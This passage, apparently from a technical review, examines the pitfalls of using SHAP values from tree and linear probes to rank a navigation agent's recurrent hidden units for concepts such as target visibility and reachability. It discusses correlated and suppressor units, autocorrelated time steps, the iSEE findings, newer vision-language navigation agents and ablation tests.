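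φ<sub>h3</sub> = (1/3)(0.25) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(0.5) + (1/3)(0) = 1/6

By symmetry h1 also gets 1/6, which leaves 5/12 for h2.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State (1,1,1), interventional | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| State (1,1,1), conditional | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| Average absolute value, interventional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average absolute value, conditional | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the overall ranking, h1 and h2 no longer tie for first. h1 now shares its credit equally with its copy, and h2 leads because it has no copy. The copy ranks level with h1, even though the tree tests h1 every time and never tests the copy.

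Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard such a result as a mistake. In their simpler example, the output equals x<sub>1</sub>, and x<sub>2</sub> is a copy of x<sub>1</sub> that the function ignores. Conditional Shapley values still give x<sub>2</sub> a credit of x<sub>1</sub>/2 − 1/4, which is never zero when the inputs are 0 or 1. They think an attribution should show how changing an input would affect the output, and changing x<sub>2</sub> would not affect it.

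### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function is right in general. Interventional values are "true to the model", in that they give credit only to inputs the model uses. Conditional values are "true to the data", because they spread credit over all inputs that carry the relevant information. (The labels are easy to confuse. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, swap them when they summarise this argument.)

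Chen and colleagues illustrate each use with an experiment. In the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional values than by conditional values. Conditional values had given credit to features that the model didn't use, and changing those features had no effect.

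The other experiment used 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response. Chen and colleagues fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes at each position in the ranking, because they also credited informative genes that the lasso had dropped.

Research on hidden units resembles both cases. Interventional values show which units a given probe relies on. But researchers usually fit a probe to learn where the agent represents a concept, and the probe is only a tool, like the lasso. For that purpose, a ranking that omits h3 because the trees used h1 is incomplete. It could also mislead someone who later ablates h1 and sees no change in the agent's behaviour. They might conclude that the agent doesn't use the concept, when it can still get it from h3.

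Using conditional values instead is difficult, however, because they require an estimate of how every set of units depends on every other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) counts this extra modelling among their serious problems. Even for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the exact method of Chen and colleagues takes time that doubles with each added input, so a researcher with 512 units would have to rely on sampling and approximation. Conditional values also credit a unit for any correlation, even an accidental one, with the units that the probe uses.

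### Hidden states that never occur

The interventional value function has the opposite weakness, because it mixes current and background states and so may evaluate the probe on hidden states that the agent never produces. In the three-unit example, it evaluates the probe on states where h1 is 1 and h3 is 0. This is harmless because the tree ignores h3.

Assuming independence can distort the ranking when a probe uses two units that are always equal. Suppose h1 and h3 are such units, and a linear probe has learned the output 10h1 − 9h3. This output always equals h1 and ranges from 0 to 1. When both units are 1, the linear formula gives h1 a SHAP value of 5 and h3 a value of −4.5. These add up correctly to 0.5, but their sizes reflect outputs such as 10 or −9, which would occur only if the two units differed. Both units would probably rank above units that affect the real output more. Their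 conditional SHAP values would be 0.25 each.

Linear probes often learn large opposing weights like these when units are nearly identical and training does not penalise large weights. Trees are less prone to this, because the value in each leaf comes from real hidden states. A sum of many trees can still give strange outputs for a mixed state, because that state may reach a combination of leaves that no real state reaches.

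### Does TreeSHAP assume independence?

Researchers disagree about whether TreeSHAP assumes the inputs are independent. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, say the path-dependent version implicitly does. When a tree tests a missing input, the algorithm weights the two branches the same way regardless of the known inputs, as if those inputs carried no further information about the missing one. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, write that neither version of TreeSHAP assumes independence.

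Both the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP can be computed for correlated inputs, and each gives valid Shapley values for its own value function. Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however those inputs are related in the outside world, so an experimenter could set some of them and let the rest vary naturally. The interventional value function describes that experiment and doesn't require the inputs to be independent.

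Reading the result as a conditional expectation assumes that the inputs are mutually independent, because otherwise the interventional and conditional value functions differ, as Sarpong and Commey note. In the three-unit example, the conditional v(h3) is 0.5, but both versions of TreeSHAP use 0.25, which would be correct only if h3 were independent of h1. The iSEE paper's SHAP values define v(S) as an expectation given the known units, so TreeSHAP only approximates them, and the approximation is worst for strongly correlated units.

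The path-dependent version is harder to interpret than the interventional one. Filom and colleagues prove that the two coincide when the inputs are independent, but that otherwise the path-dependent version estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional value function, even with unlimited data. It can also give different values for two trees that compute the same function.

Their example has two inputs, which can stand for two hidden units. The output is 2.03 whenever unit 2 is low. If unit 2 is high, the output is 1 when unit 1 is low and 2 when unit 1 is high. One tree tests unit 2 first, the other tests unit 1 first, and they always give the same output. Filom and colleagues chose the data so that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to produce either tree: both units are low in 33% of cases, only unit 2 is low in 1%, only unit 1 is low in 27%, and both are high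 in 39%. Path-dependent SHAP then orders the units differently for the two trees in at least 27% of cases. With the same numbers, the overall ranking changes too:

| Average absolute SHAP value | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests unit 2 first | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests unit 1 first | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.34 | 0.32 |

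Filom and colleagues built this case to show what can go wrong, but the two versions often agree in practice. Campbell and colleagues found them nearly identical on several datasets, with a much larger gap between TreeSHAP and their own method. Padi and colleagues used 13 features of students' earlier work to predict whether they would answer questions correctly, and the two versions ranked those features almost identically. It is uncertain how far this carries over to 512 hidden units, but computing both versions and comparing the rankings is a simple check. Agreement would not rule out problems with copied units, since both versions ignore a unit that the trees never test.

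Campbell and colleagues also object that both versions can credit a unit the tree never tested. In the state (0,0,0), a tree that tests h1 first outputs 0 without testing h2, yet SHAP gives h2 a value of −0.125 because of branches that this state never reaches. Their alternative, Eject, stops at the first test of a missing input and returns the average value at that point in the tree. It gives h2 zero and h1 the full −0.25. But as with the Saabas method, the result depends on the order of the tests, so Eject seems a worse choice than SHAP for a researcher who cares about what the units encode and not about the path through a particular tree.

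### Redundant units and unstable rankings

When two hidden units carry the same information, the probe's training determines which one gets the credit. At each branch, gradient boosting uses the test that most reduces the training error. If h3 is an exact copy of h1, the two tie, and an arbitrary rule such as column order breaks the tie. If they are near copies, noise in the training episodes determines which one is used. Many researchers also train each tree on a random sample of the time steps or units, so the random seed can change the outcome.

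Suppose a second fit uses h3 wherever the first used h1. The two probes make the same predictions on every state the agent produces, but h3 rises from zero to take h1's place in the tie for first, and h1 falls to zero. Each ranking correctly describes its own probe, but a claim such as "h1 encodes the concept and h3 does not" would be false in both cases.

The trees may also divide their tests among the copies, so that each copy gets only part of the credit. If ten copies share an average absolute SHAP value of 0.30 equally, each has 0.03 and ranks below a unit with 0.05 that has no copies. A list of the top units could then omit the most important information in the hidden state because the agent stores it in many units.

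Some changes to the procedure reduce these problems. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model whose penalty favors using correlated inputs together, and the interventional ranking recovered more of the true genes. The nearest equivalent for trees is to give each tree a random subset of the hidden units, so that different trees use different copies. Correlated units can also be grouped, with the credit divided among the groups first. Filom and colleagues discuss the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups, and cite evidence that grouping makes attributions more stable.

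Rankings can be stable even when features are correlated. Padi and colleagues used 13 student features, some of them strongly correlated, with one pair reaching 0.92 on the larger dataset. When they refitted their boosted trees with three base seeds and five splits of the students for each, the rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.989 and 1. But 13 features with distinct meanings are less likely to duplicate each other than 512 learned hidden units. The top few units might keep their places while hundreds of weak ones change order. Refitting the probe several times would show how far down the ranking can be trusted.

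### Units that only cancel noise

A probe can also need a unit that carries no information about the concept. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example that goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues in 2014. Applied to hidden units, it goes as follows. Let z be 1 when the target is visible and −1 when it isn't, each half the time. Unit A holds z plus some unrelated noise, and unit B holds only the noise:

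A = z + η, B = η

The noise η might be the agent's turning speed. Unit B is independent of visibility, so it can't help predict visibility on its own. But a linear probe with weights of 1 on A and −1 on B computes A − B = z, so it is always right.

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of unit A alone predicts visibility correctly only 63% of the time. The linear formula gives average absolute SHAP values of about 2.5 for A and 2.4 for B, so the two units look almost equally important for visibility, although B has no association with it.

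Changing the value function helps only partly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that whether Shapley values give credit to suppressors can depend on the value function. With conditional values, B gets no credit when it becomes known first, because B alone carries no information about z, but it still gets credit when it becomes known after A. In this example, the average credit is about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

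Wilming and colleagues treat credit for a suppressor as an error, because they call an input important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They show that permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows after shuffling an input, also credits suppressors, so the problem is not limited to SHAP. But B is arguably important to the probe, whose accuracy would fall from 100% to 63% without it. An agent's final layer could use B in the same way, to remove the noise from A. The credit is misleading only when someone reads the ranking as a list of units that represent the concept.

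Haufe and colleagues proposed a simple correction for linear probes, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the unit and the probe's output. In the example, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B. Neuroscientists use the correction because decoders of brain activity have the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to a brain area only to cancel correlated noise. The covariance can be computed for a tree probe too, although it would miss a non-linear association. The earlier check for a unit's sign, which compares its average activation with the target in view and out of view, would also show the problem with B, since its two averages would be equal.

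Boosted trees probably rely on suppressors less than linear probes do. Training adds tests to a tree one at a time, and testing the suppressor B first would not reduce the error. B becomes useful only after a test on A, and approximating A − B takes many more tests. An ensemble of many trees of depth 10 could still do it.

### Time steps are not independent samples

The iSEE probes were trained on about 28,000 time steps from only 59 episodes. The agent moves a short distance or turns between steps, and the GRU carries over much of its old state, so neighbouring steps are near-duplicates. They contain far less information than the same number of independent observations.

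A standard time series formula gives a rough estimate of how much correlation between steps reduces the effective sample size. If a unit and a label each have a correlation of ρ between neighbouring steps, and this correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, then n steps are worth about n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) independent ones for estimating the correlation between the unit and the label. With ρ = 0.98, 28,000 steps are worth about 570, or ten per episode. For anything that stays fixed during an episode, such as the layout of the room, the sample size is at most 59, the number of episodes. The safest sample size to use is the number of episodes, or the number of rooms if several episodes share a room.

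Two quantities that drift slowly and independently will often rise together, or move in opposite directions, for most of an episode. Statisticians call this a nonsense correlation. With 512 units, some will almost certainly correlate in this way with a slowly changing concept such as distance from the starting point. The probe's trees can fit these correlations. A tree with 1,024 leaves has an average of only 27 training steps per leaf, so a single leaf could memorise one short stretch of one episode.

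Testing the probe on new episodes protects against accidental drift, because the same drift is unlikely to recur. Dwivedi and colleagues did this by using separate rooms for validation. If they had split individual steps at random instead, nearly every test step would have had a close neighbour in the training data, and a probe could have scored well by memorizing that data.

Padi and colleagues found a related fault in their student data. The file repeated some answers several times, so a student's recent accuracy sometimes included the answer that the model was supposed to predict. On the repeated rows, recent accuracy alone separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.965, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the first copies, it scored 0.674. Removing the duplicates lowered the model's accuracy and changed the importance results.

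Testing on new episodes does not protect against drift that occurs in every episode. Suppose one unit tracks elapsed time, and the person who recorded the routes usually moved away from the starting point as time passed. The unit will then predict distance from the start in the validation rooms too, and SHAP will rank it highly, even if it carries no other information about distance. Adding the step number to the probe's inputs would help detect this, since a unit that only tracks time should lose much of its credit. Another test is to pair each episode's hidden states with the labels from a different episode. A probe that still predicts well must be using something that all episodes have in common.

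The same reasoning applies to error bars. Padi and colleagues first treated 15 overlapping training runs as independent, which gave intervals as narrow as ±0.001. In their revised analysis, they resampled whole students, keeping each student's answers together. The equivalent for a navigation agent is to draw whole episodes at random with replacement, refit the probe and recompute the ranking. At 8 seconds per probe, 100 refits would take about 13 minutes, plus the time for the SHAP values. If a unit is in the top ten in 95 of the 100 refits, its place there does not depend on a few unusual episodes.

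### Variation too small to matter

A decision tree's predictions don't depend on the scale of a unit's activation. Each split depends only on whether the activation is above a threshold, so multiplying both the activation and the threshold by one millionth leaves every prediction unchanged. This is convenient in ordinary data analysis because analysts don't have to convert the inputs to a common scale first.

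A tree's insensitivity to scale is a weakness when ranking hidden units, because a unit's scale affects what the agent does. Suppose a unit is 0.50001 when the target is visible and 0.50000 when it is not. A tree can separate the two cases perfectly with one test, and SHAP can give the unit all the credit. But the agent's final layer multiplies the unit by a fixed weight. With a weight of 10, the difference changes an action's score by 0.0001, which has practically no effect on the agent's behavior. This problem occurs in practice, since a nearly constant unit came first in one of iSEE's own rankings.

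The size of a SHAP value doesn't show how much the unit varies, because it measures the change in the probe's output. A linear probe can also give a large SHAP value to a unit that barely varies if its weights are free to grow, since a weight 100,000 times larger makes up for a variation 100,000 times smaller. A penalty on large weights prevents this, unless the researcher has first rescaled all the units to the same spread, as many people do by default.

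The simplest safeguard is to report each unit's standard deviation next to its SHAP value. A researcher can also multiply that standard deviation by the unit's weights in the agent's final layer, which shows how much the unit typically changes the score of each action. This measures only the unit's direct effect on the current action. The unit also feeds back into the GRU, where later steps could amplify a small difference. Alternatively, a researcher can add a little random noise to every unit before fitting the probe. This hides variations smaller than the noise, so the trees can use only larger ones.

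## Decoding studies: what SHAP found in navigation agents

### Four agents and their untrained controls

Dwivedi and colleagues presented iSEE at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2022. They studied four trained agents, two that did ObjectNav and two that did PointNav. In each pair, one agent processed its camera frames with ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and the other used a small convolutional network. Each agent had its own control, which had the same architecture but an untrained recurrent layer.

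A GRU with random weights still has a memory. It mixes each new input with its previous state in an arbitrary way, and a probe may be able to undo the mixing. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that had to measure the time between two flashes on a screen and then wait equally long. One version kept random weights in its recurrent layer throughout training, yet it learned the task as well as the version with a trained recurrent layer, because the layers around the random memory learned to use it. A probe could also use the random memory in an iSEE control, so only the margin by which a trained agent beats its control is evidence of learning.

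The study trained only one agent for each combination of task and encoder, so it can't separate the effect of the encoder from random variation between training runs. Unit 10 in one agent also has no special relation to unit 10 in another, and a second training run would probably put a similar signal in different units.

### Recording on routes that a person chose

Because all eight agents followed the same human-steered routes, they received the same camera frames. If a probe does better on one agent than on another, the difference must come from the agents' networks or goal inputs.

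In their study of blind agents, Wijmans and colleagues instead let the trained agent choose its path and then moved the untrained control along it. This keeps the trained agent on its own route, but each trained agent then produces a different set of recordings, which makes trained agents harder to compare with each other.

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) give three other reasons not to record an agent on routes it chooses itself: the agent sometimes takes poor or random paths, the recordings may lack the paths an analysis needs, and a path alone doesn't reveal whether the network chose it or only reacted to its surroundings. Their agent had a GRU and solved mazes of 10 by 10 squares. They repeated the same route, or the same sequence of observations, until the agent's hidden state settled into a repeating cycle. This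 gives cleaner data than human steering or free movement, but only about well-practised behaviour.

The main drawback of human steering is that the agent's actions no longer follow from its hidden state. If the hidden state would lead the agent to turn left but the person moves it forward, the next frame shows a scene that the agent's own choice would not have produced. After several such steps, the GRU may reach hidden states that rarely or never occur when the agent steers itself, and the probe learns from those states.

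Human steering also makes it impossible to study concepts about the agent's own plans. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on an agent's GRU state to predict its position at each of the next 20 steps, or about six seconds. The average error in unfamiliar scenes was 0.77 metres. They treat this as evidence of short-term plans in memory, because such accurate predictions require some information about the agent's upcoming actions. On a human-steered route, the same probe would mostly measure how predictable the person was.

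An agent can use its own movements as memory. Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent with no recurrent layer, and it learned to time intervals by moving its gaze along a fixed path and using its current gaze position to tell how much time had passed. A navigation agent with a GRU has less need to use its movements this way, but it could still partly rely on them, and a person controlling the agent would disrupt this.

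A study of newer agents suggests that results on fixed routes can differ greatly from results in free movement. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, ran four models along correct routes and blurred some of the past images that the models take as input. They measured how much the predicted actions changed, then let the models steer themselves with the same blurring. CorrectNav's actions changed substantially on the fixed routes, yet it held up best when steering itself. With 90% of the past images blurred, its success rate fell from 56% to 36%. AwareVLN's actions changed less on the fixed routes, but its success rate fell from 58% to 16%. (The changes in actions are not strictly comparable, because the two models predict different numbers of steps at a time.) Tests on fixed routes can't show whether a model would recover from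 a bad action or make things worse.

The iSEE recordings are still suitable for studying what a probe can decode. A simple check on the rankings would be to record the trained agents while they steer themselves, apply the existing probes without refitting them, and see whether the scores and the top units stay the same.

### Which concepts the probes could decode

Dwivedi and colleagues could decode from the trained agents which nearby points were reachable, whether the target was visible, and how far the agent had moved from its starting point. They had little success decoding collisions.

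For reachability straight ahead, the probe's predictions correlated with the labels at 0.45 and had a ROC AUC of 0.75. The ROC AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen time step where the point is reachable than to a randomly chosen one where it isn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

These two figures indicate roughly the same accuracy. If the point is reachable half the time, and the probe's scores for reachable and unreachable points follow normal distributions of equal width, a ROC AUC of 0.75 implies a correlation of about 0.43. The best single cut-off would then classify about 68% of the time steps correctly. So the hidden state contains information about free floor ahead, but a SHAP ranking for this concept explains a probe that is often wrong.

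The scores were highest for points in front of the agent and lower for points behind it. This is at least partly because the current camera frame shows the floor ahead, while information about the floor behind has to come from memory. The agent also has more use for information about the floor ahead, since its next step forward depends on it.

Other studies found a similar limit. Janny and colleagues trained a probe to draw a map of the free space within a three-metre square around their robot from the robot's memory alone. The map matched the building well, but its errors were large in the area the robot's depth sensors could not cover. Wijmans and colleagues decoded maps of whole routes from their blind agents, and these overlapped with the true maps by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for untrained networks. They found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map in agents with a depth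 camera. They suspect that an agent that can see has easier ways to solve the task and so needs a map less.

The labels may also contribute to the pattern. A person exploring a room mostly walks forward, so the agent has often just been at the point two steps behind it, which means that point is reachable. If this label is "yes" nearly all the time, a probe has little variation to predict, and the correlation will be low even if the agent remembers the floor behind it perfectly. Reporting how often each of the 36 points was reachable would show whether this happened.

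The poor result for collisions contrasts with the 98% accuracy that Wijmans and colleagues achieved on blind agents. The difference is probably because blind agents rely more on collisions. A blind agent finds walls by bumping into them and then follows them, and it can detect a collision because its coordinates don't change after a forward move. An agent with a camera can see the wall in advance. Capable agents rarely collide, so the iSEE agents had little need to track collisions during training, and the deliberate collisions in the recordings may have been unfamiliar to them.

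Distance from the starting point gives the clearest sign of learned memory, because a camera frame does not show where the episode began and the probes could not predict this distance from the untrained controls. Target distance is less informative for PointNav agents because they receive the goal's location as an input. A probe could decode target distance from a GRU that only passed that input along.

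### Why untrained PointNav networks predict reachability

The probes also predicted reachability from the untrained PointNav networks, which surprised Dwivedi and colleagues because an untrained network can't have learned to look for obstacles. They traced the result to the network's inputs by removing sensor information and repeating the analysis.

The obvious difference between the two tasks is the goal input. An ObjectNav agent receives the same object name at every step, while a PointNav agent usually receives the goal's distance and direction from its current position, which change as it moves. A random GRU that mixes successive readings will therefore contain some information about whether the agent has been moving freely. An agent that has just walked several steps down a corridor is more likely to have free floor ahead than one that has been stuck in a corner. This is only a plausible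 mechanism, but it would explain how information about obstacles could get into a network that has not learned to represent them.

This result means that, for reachability in PointNav agents, a ranking from the trained agent alone does not show whether training shaped a unit or the unit just happens to carry the input. Ranking the control's units too would help. If SHAP values are concentrated in a few units of the trained agent but spread across many units of the control, training has at least changed how the network stores the information.

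### The units at the top of the rankings

Dwivedi and colleagues identify units 10 and 477 as important for predicting whether the target is visible, and unit 402 for predicting whether an obstacle is directly ahead. Average absolute SHAP values fall sharply after the top few units, which suggests that the probe gets most of its information about a concept from a few of the 512 hidden units.

High activations of units 10 and 477 push the visibility probe's output in opposite directions, but the two units may carry the same information. If unit 477 always falls when unit 10 rises, the probe could use either one alone. If they respond to different things, such as objects in the left and right halves of the frame, dropping either would lose information. The correlation between their activations would help distinguish these cases.

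The sharp drop may occur because the agent stores the concept in only a few units, or because it also stores near-copies in many other units that the trees did not use.

Wijmans and colleagues refitted their linear probe for collisions with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They kept only the 10 units with the largest weights, out of 3,072, and still predicted collisions with 96% accuracy, compared with 98% from all of them. This shows that 10 units are enough, but not whether the other 3,062 also contain the information. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the 10 and fit the probe again. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the short list would reflect the probe's selection rather than how the agent stores collisions.

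Wijmans and colleagues plotted the activations of the same ten units in two dimensions and found four clusters: collisions, forward moves without a collision, and two kinds of turn. The units therefore also distinguish the agent's last action, though someone who had seen only the ranking might have called them "collision units". Unit 10 in iSEE could likewise rank near the top for several concepts, and ranking every unit for every concept would show whether it does.

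Even when a few units rank far above the rest, the low-ranked units can also add up to a large share of the total. Suppose each of the top five units has an average absolute SHAP value of 0.2 and each of the other 507 has 0.005. The top five add up to 1.0 and the rest to about 2.5. A plot of the top units would show a steep drop, but most of the movement in the probe's output would come from units left off the plot. Reporting the top units' share of the total would make this clear.

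### A top-ranked unit that hardly varies

Unit 311 ranked first for predicting distance from the starting point, even though its activation was nearly constant. Its variance was 4.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, which is a standard deviation of about 0.00007, while a GRU's activations can range from −1 to 1.

Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that unit 311 works jointly with unit 406, which is associated with the distance to the target. Units can work jointly in a tree. For example, one branch might test unit 311 only when unit 406 is high. But this doesn't explain how a nearly constant unit can help. A tree can't split on an exactly constant input, because every time step would go down the same branch. The probe must therefore be using the tiny fluctuations in unit 311, which it can do because trees ignore the scale of their inputs, and those fluctuations must be related to the distance from the start.

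Single-precision arithmetic can represent such a signal. Even just below 1, where the spacing between the unit's possible values is widest, adjacent numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so one standard deviation of unit 311 covers more than a thousand distinct values. The more important question is what the fluctuations represent.

They could be a slow signal of elapsed time, though no one appears to have tested this. At each step, a GRU unit moves some fraction z of the way from its old value towards a new candidate value n. If z and n stay roughly constant and the unit starts the episode at 0, its value after t steps is:

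h<sub>t</sub> = n[1 − (1 − z)<sup>t</sup>]

Such a unit moves slowly towards n and has a slightly different value at every step, so its value indicates how much time has passed. The iSEE recordings average about 475 steps per episode. With z = 0.01 and n = 0.00028, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.00007 over an episode of that length, the same as unit 311's. Elapsed time could then help predict distance from the start, which tends to grow early in an episode.

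Recurrent agents can learn to keep time when a task rewards them for it. In the agent of Deverett and colleagues, overall activity in the recurrent layer rose steadily between the two flashes, then fell back to its starting level by the time the agent had to act. But navigation doesn't explicitly reward timekeeping, and a unit that varies by 0.00007 would be a poor clock for a navigation agent, even if a decision tree can decode time from it.

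The controls provide some evidence against the clock explanation. If elapsed time were enough to predict distance from the start, and untrained GRUs also tracked it, the probes should have succeeded on the controls, but they failed. This isn't conclusive, because an untrained GRU may stop tracking elapsed time too soon. The longest intervals in Deverett and colleagues' experiment were 100 frames, while an iSEE episode lasts several times as long. Training could have produced a unit whose activation changes much more slowly than those in a GRU with random weights.

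Saturation is another possibility. A GRU computes candidate values with the tanh function, which flattens out near 1. Raising the input from 5 to 5.5 raises the output only from 0.99991 to 0.99997. A unit held near the top of its range shrinks any signal to a similarly small change, so unit 311 might carry real information about distance in the fifth decimal place.

The recordings needed to test both ideas are public, in the allenai repository. If unit 311 is a clock, its activation should follow nearly the same curve against the step number in every episode, whatever the route. If it is saturated, its average should be close to 1 or −1, and its fluctuations should follow the agent's movements. Either way, the ranking would describe the probe correctly, but it would be wrong to say that the agent stores its distance from the start in unit 311.

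### Later studies of agents' units

No later study appears to have used SHAP to rank an agent's hidden units by how much they matter for predicting a concept, so the published evidence comes from one study of four trained agents in one simulator. Researchers have continued to apply Shapley values to agents and to look for concepts in single units, but separately.

The most similar study, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022), appeared in the same month as iSEE. It calculated Shapley values for the nodes of a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The payoff was the game score with different sets of nodes switched off, so the nodes' values add up to the intact network's average score of 337. The study used no probe and no concepts, so its ranking shows how much each node contributes to playing well, not what the node represents.

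The robot study by Janny and colleagues also includes a Shapley analysis, but it measures how much each of the robot's sensors contributes to navigation performance. Odometry (the robot's estimate of its own movement) and depth scans mattered most, and the colour camera mattered much less. They studied the robot's memory only by probing and resetting it, and did not rank its units.

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects single units to concepts in agents that play blackjack and land a simulated spacecraft. For each unit, the method searches for the concept whose occurrence best overlaps with the unit's activity. It can combine simple concepts with "and", "or" and "not", so a unit might match "low altitude and not upright". The search runs in the opposite direction from iSEE, starting from a unit and looking for a concept.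 Because it tests each unit alone, it avoids dividing credit between correlated units but would miss units that are informative only in combination.

*neuro2voc* (2025) used nearly the same method in neuroscience. It trained XGBoost classifiers to predict vocal syllables from the activity of recorded brain cells, then used TreeSHAP to find the most important cells for each syllable. It also computed SHAP interaction values for pairs of cells and compared them with the correlations between the cells' firing rates. The same comparison on iSEE's units could show whether pairs that a probe uses jointly, such as 311 and 406, also have correlated activations in the agent.

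| Study | What receives credit | What it receives credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Dwivedi and colleagues | hidden units | a probe's prediction of a concept |
| Fakhar and Hilgetag | network nodes | the game score |
| Janny and colleagues | sensors | success rate and SPL |
| *ReShap* | features of the agent's state | the policy's output |
| *neuro2voc* | recorded brain cells | a classifier's prediction of a syllable |

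### Agents based on vision-language models

Agents like those in iSEE are still in use. Janny and colleagues controlled a robot with a two-layer GRU, and it reached its goal in 92.5% of real-world trials. But many navigation agents of 2025 and 2026 start from a vision-language model (VLM), a large network trained on images and text, which researchers fine-tune to output actions. *FutureNav* (2026) describes a shift to VLMs among agents that follow written directions. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning a VLM the dominant approach for finding objects. The *StopWatch* agent learns by imitating an expert program, not from rewards.

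The biggest change for SHAP rankings in VLM agents is the lack of a single memory vector. Many of these agents instead receive selected past frames again at each step. If the agent passed a bowl 20 steps ago, the frame showing it may still be among the inputs, so no unit has to store that information between steps. Activations also differ across layers and input positions, so a researcher has to choose where to attach the probe, and a concept that is missing in one place may be present in another.

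These models are also much larger. Makowski and colleagues examined one with 18,944 units in the intermediate stage of each layer, 37 times as many as in iSEE's GRU. Computing the values with TreeSHAP would remain practical, but interpreting them would be harder. With 28,000 time steps, there would be fewer than two time steps per unit, so the trees would be much more likely to fit accidental correlations. A single layer also has about 179 million pairs of units that could duplicate or interact with each other.

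A VLM offers a way to label some units without a probe. Each of these intermediate units adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and Makowski and colleagues found the 20 vocabulary items that each vector favours most. They then fixed the activations of units associated with "forward" and "turn" to favour moving forward. Left turns fell by 19.3%, but forward moves rose by only 3.2% and right turns hardly changed. The experiment covered only five episodes. The method also works only for concepts that correspond to words, so it would not find a unit for "free floor two steps ahead" unless some vocabulary item expressed that.

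Non-linear probes may be more useful for language models than for a GRU. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried to reconstruct a grid map from a language model's activations as it navigated. A small neural network identified the contents of about 70% of the cells, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps showed the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but little detail about walls. Boosted trees might also do better than the linear probe, but such a large gap makes it more plausible that the non-linear probe computed the map itself.

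Labels from written annotations need more care than the labels in AI2-THOR did. Liu and colleagues tested agents mainly in environments with annotated object names, and found that the same kind of object could be a "couch" in one scene and a "sofa" in another. Some visible objects had the wrong label or none. After checking one benchmark by hand, they discarded 23% of its episodes. A probe for target visibility trained on such labels would learn some of the annotators' habits, and SHAP would assign importance to the units that predict those habits.

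These newer agents have the most trouble with target visibility and target distance, two of iSEE's concepts. On unfamiliar object types, an agent fine-tuned by Liu and colleagues came within 0.25 metres of the target in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it walked past the target without stopping. When they gave the same agent a line of text at each step correctly listing the objects in view and the distance to the target, it succeeded in 89%.

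Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to recognise that the target is in view or to judge its distance. The experiment shows that the agent can act on this information when it arrives as text, but not whether the information was already in its activations. Makowski and colleagues note that a model may encode what it needs and fail to use it. A probe for target visibility, applied to the episodes where the agent walks past the target, could help distinguish missing information from unused information. If the probe fails, the agent's perception is the likely problem. If it succeeds, a SHAP ranking would suggest which units to examine for the unused signal.

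## Ablation experiments: does the agent need the units that rank highest?

Researchers compute a SHAP ranking from a probe and recorded hidden states, without running the agent. The ranking would be the same even if the agent's final layer ignored all of the top units. Testing whether the agent needs a unit requires ablation, which means removing the unit's information while the agent is acting and seeing how the agent's performance changes.

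In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a probe relies on differ from those that affect a language model's answers. Their probe predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They broke the activations down into 16,384 features, each a direction that can involve many units. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%.

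SHAP might do better than a ranking by weights. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both their activation and their alignment with the probe's weights, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% when they selected by alignment alone. SHAP also uses activation, since for a linear probe it multiplies a unit's weight by how far the unit's activation is from its mean.

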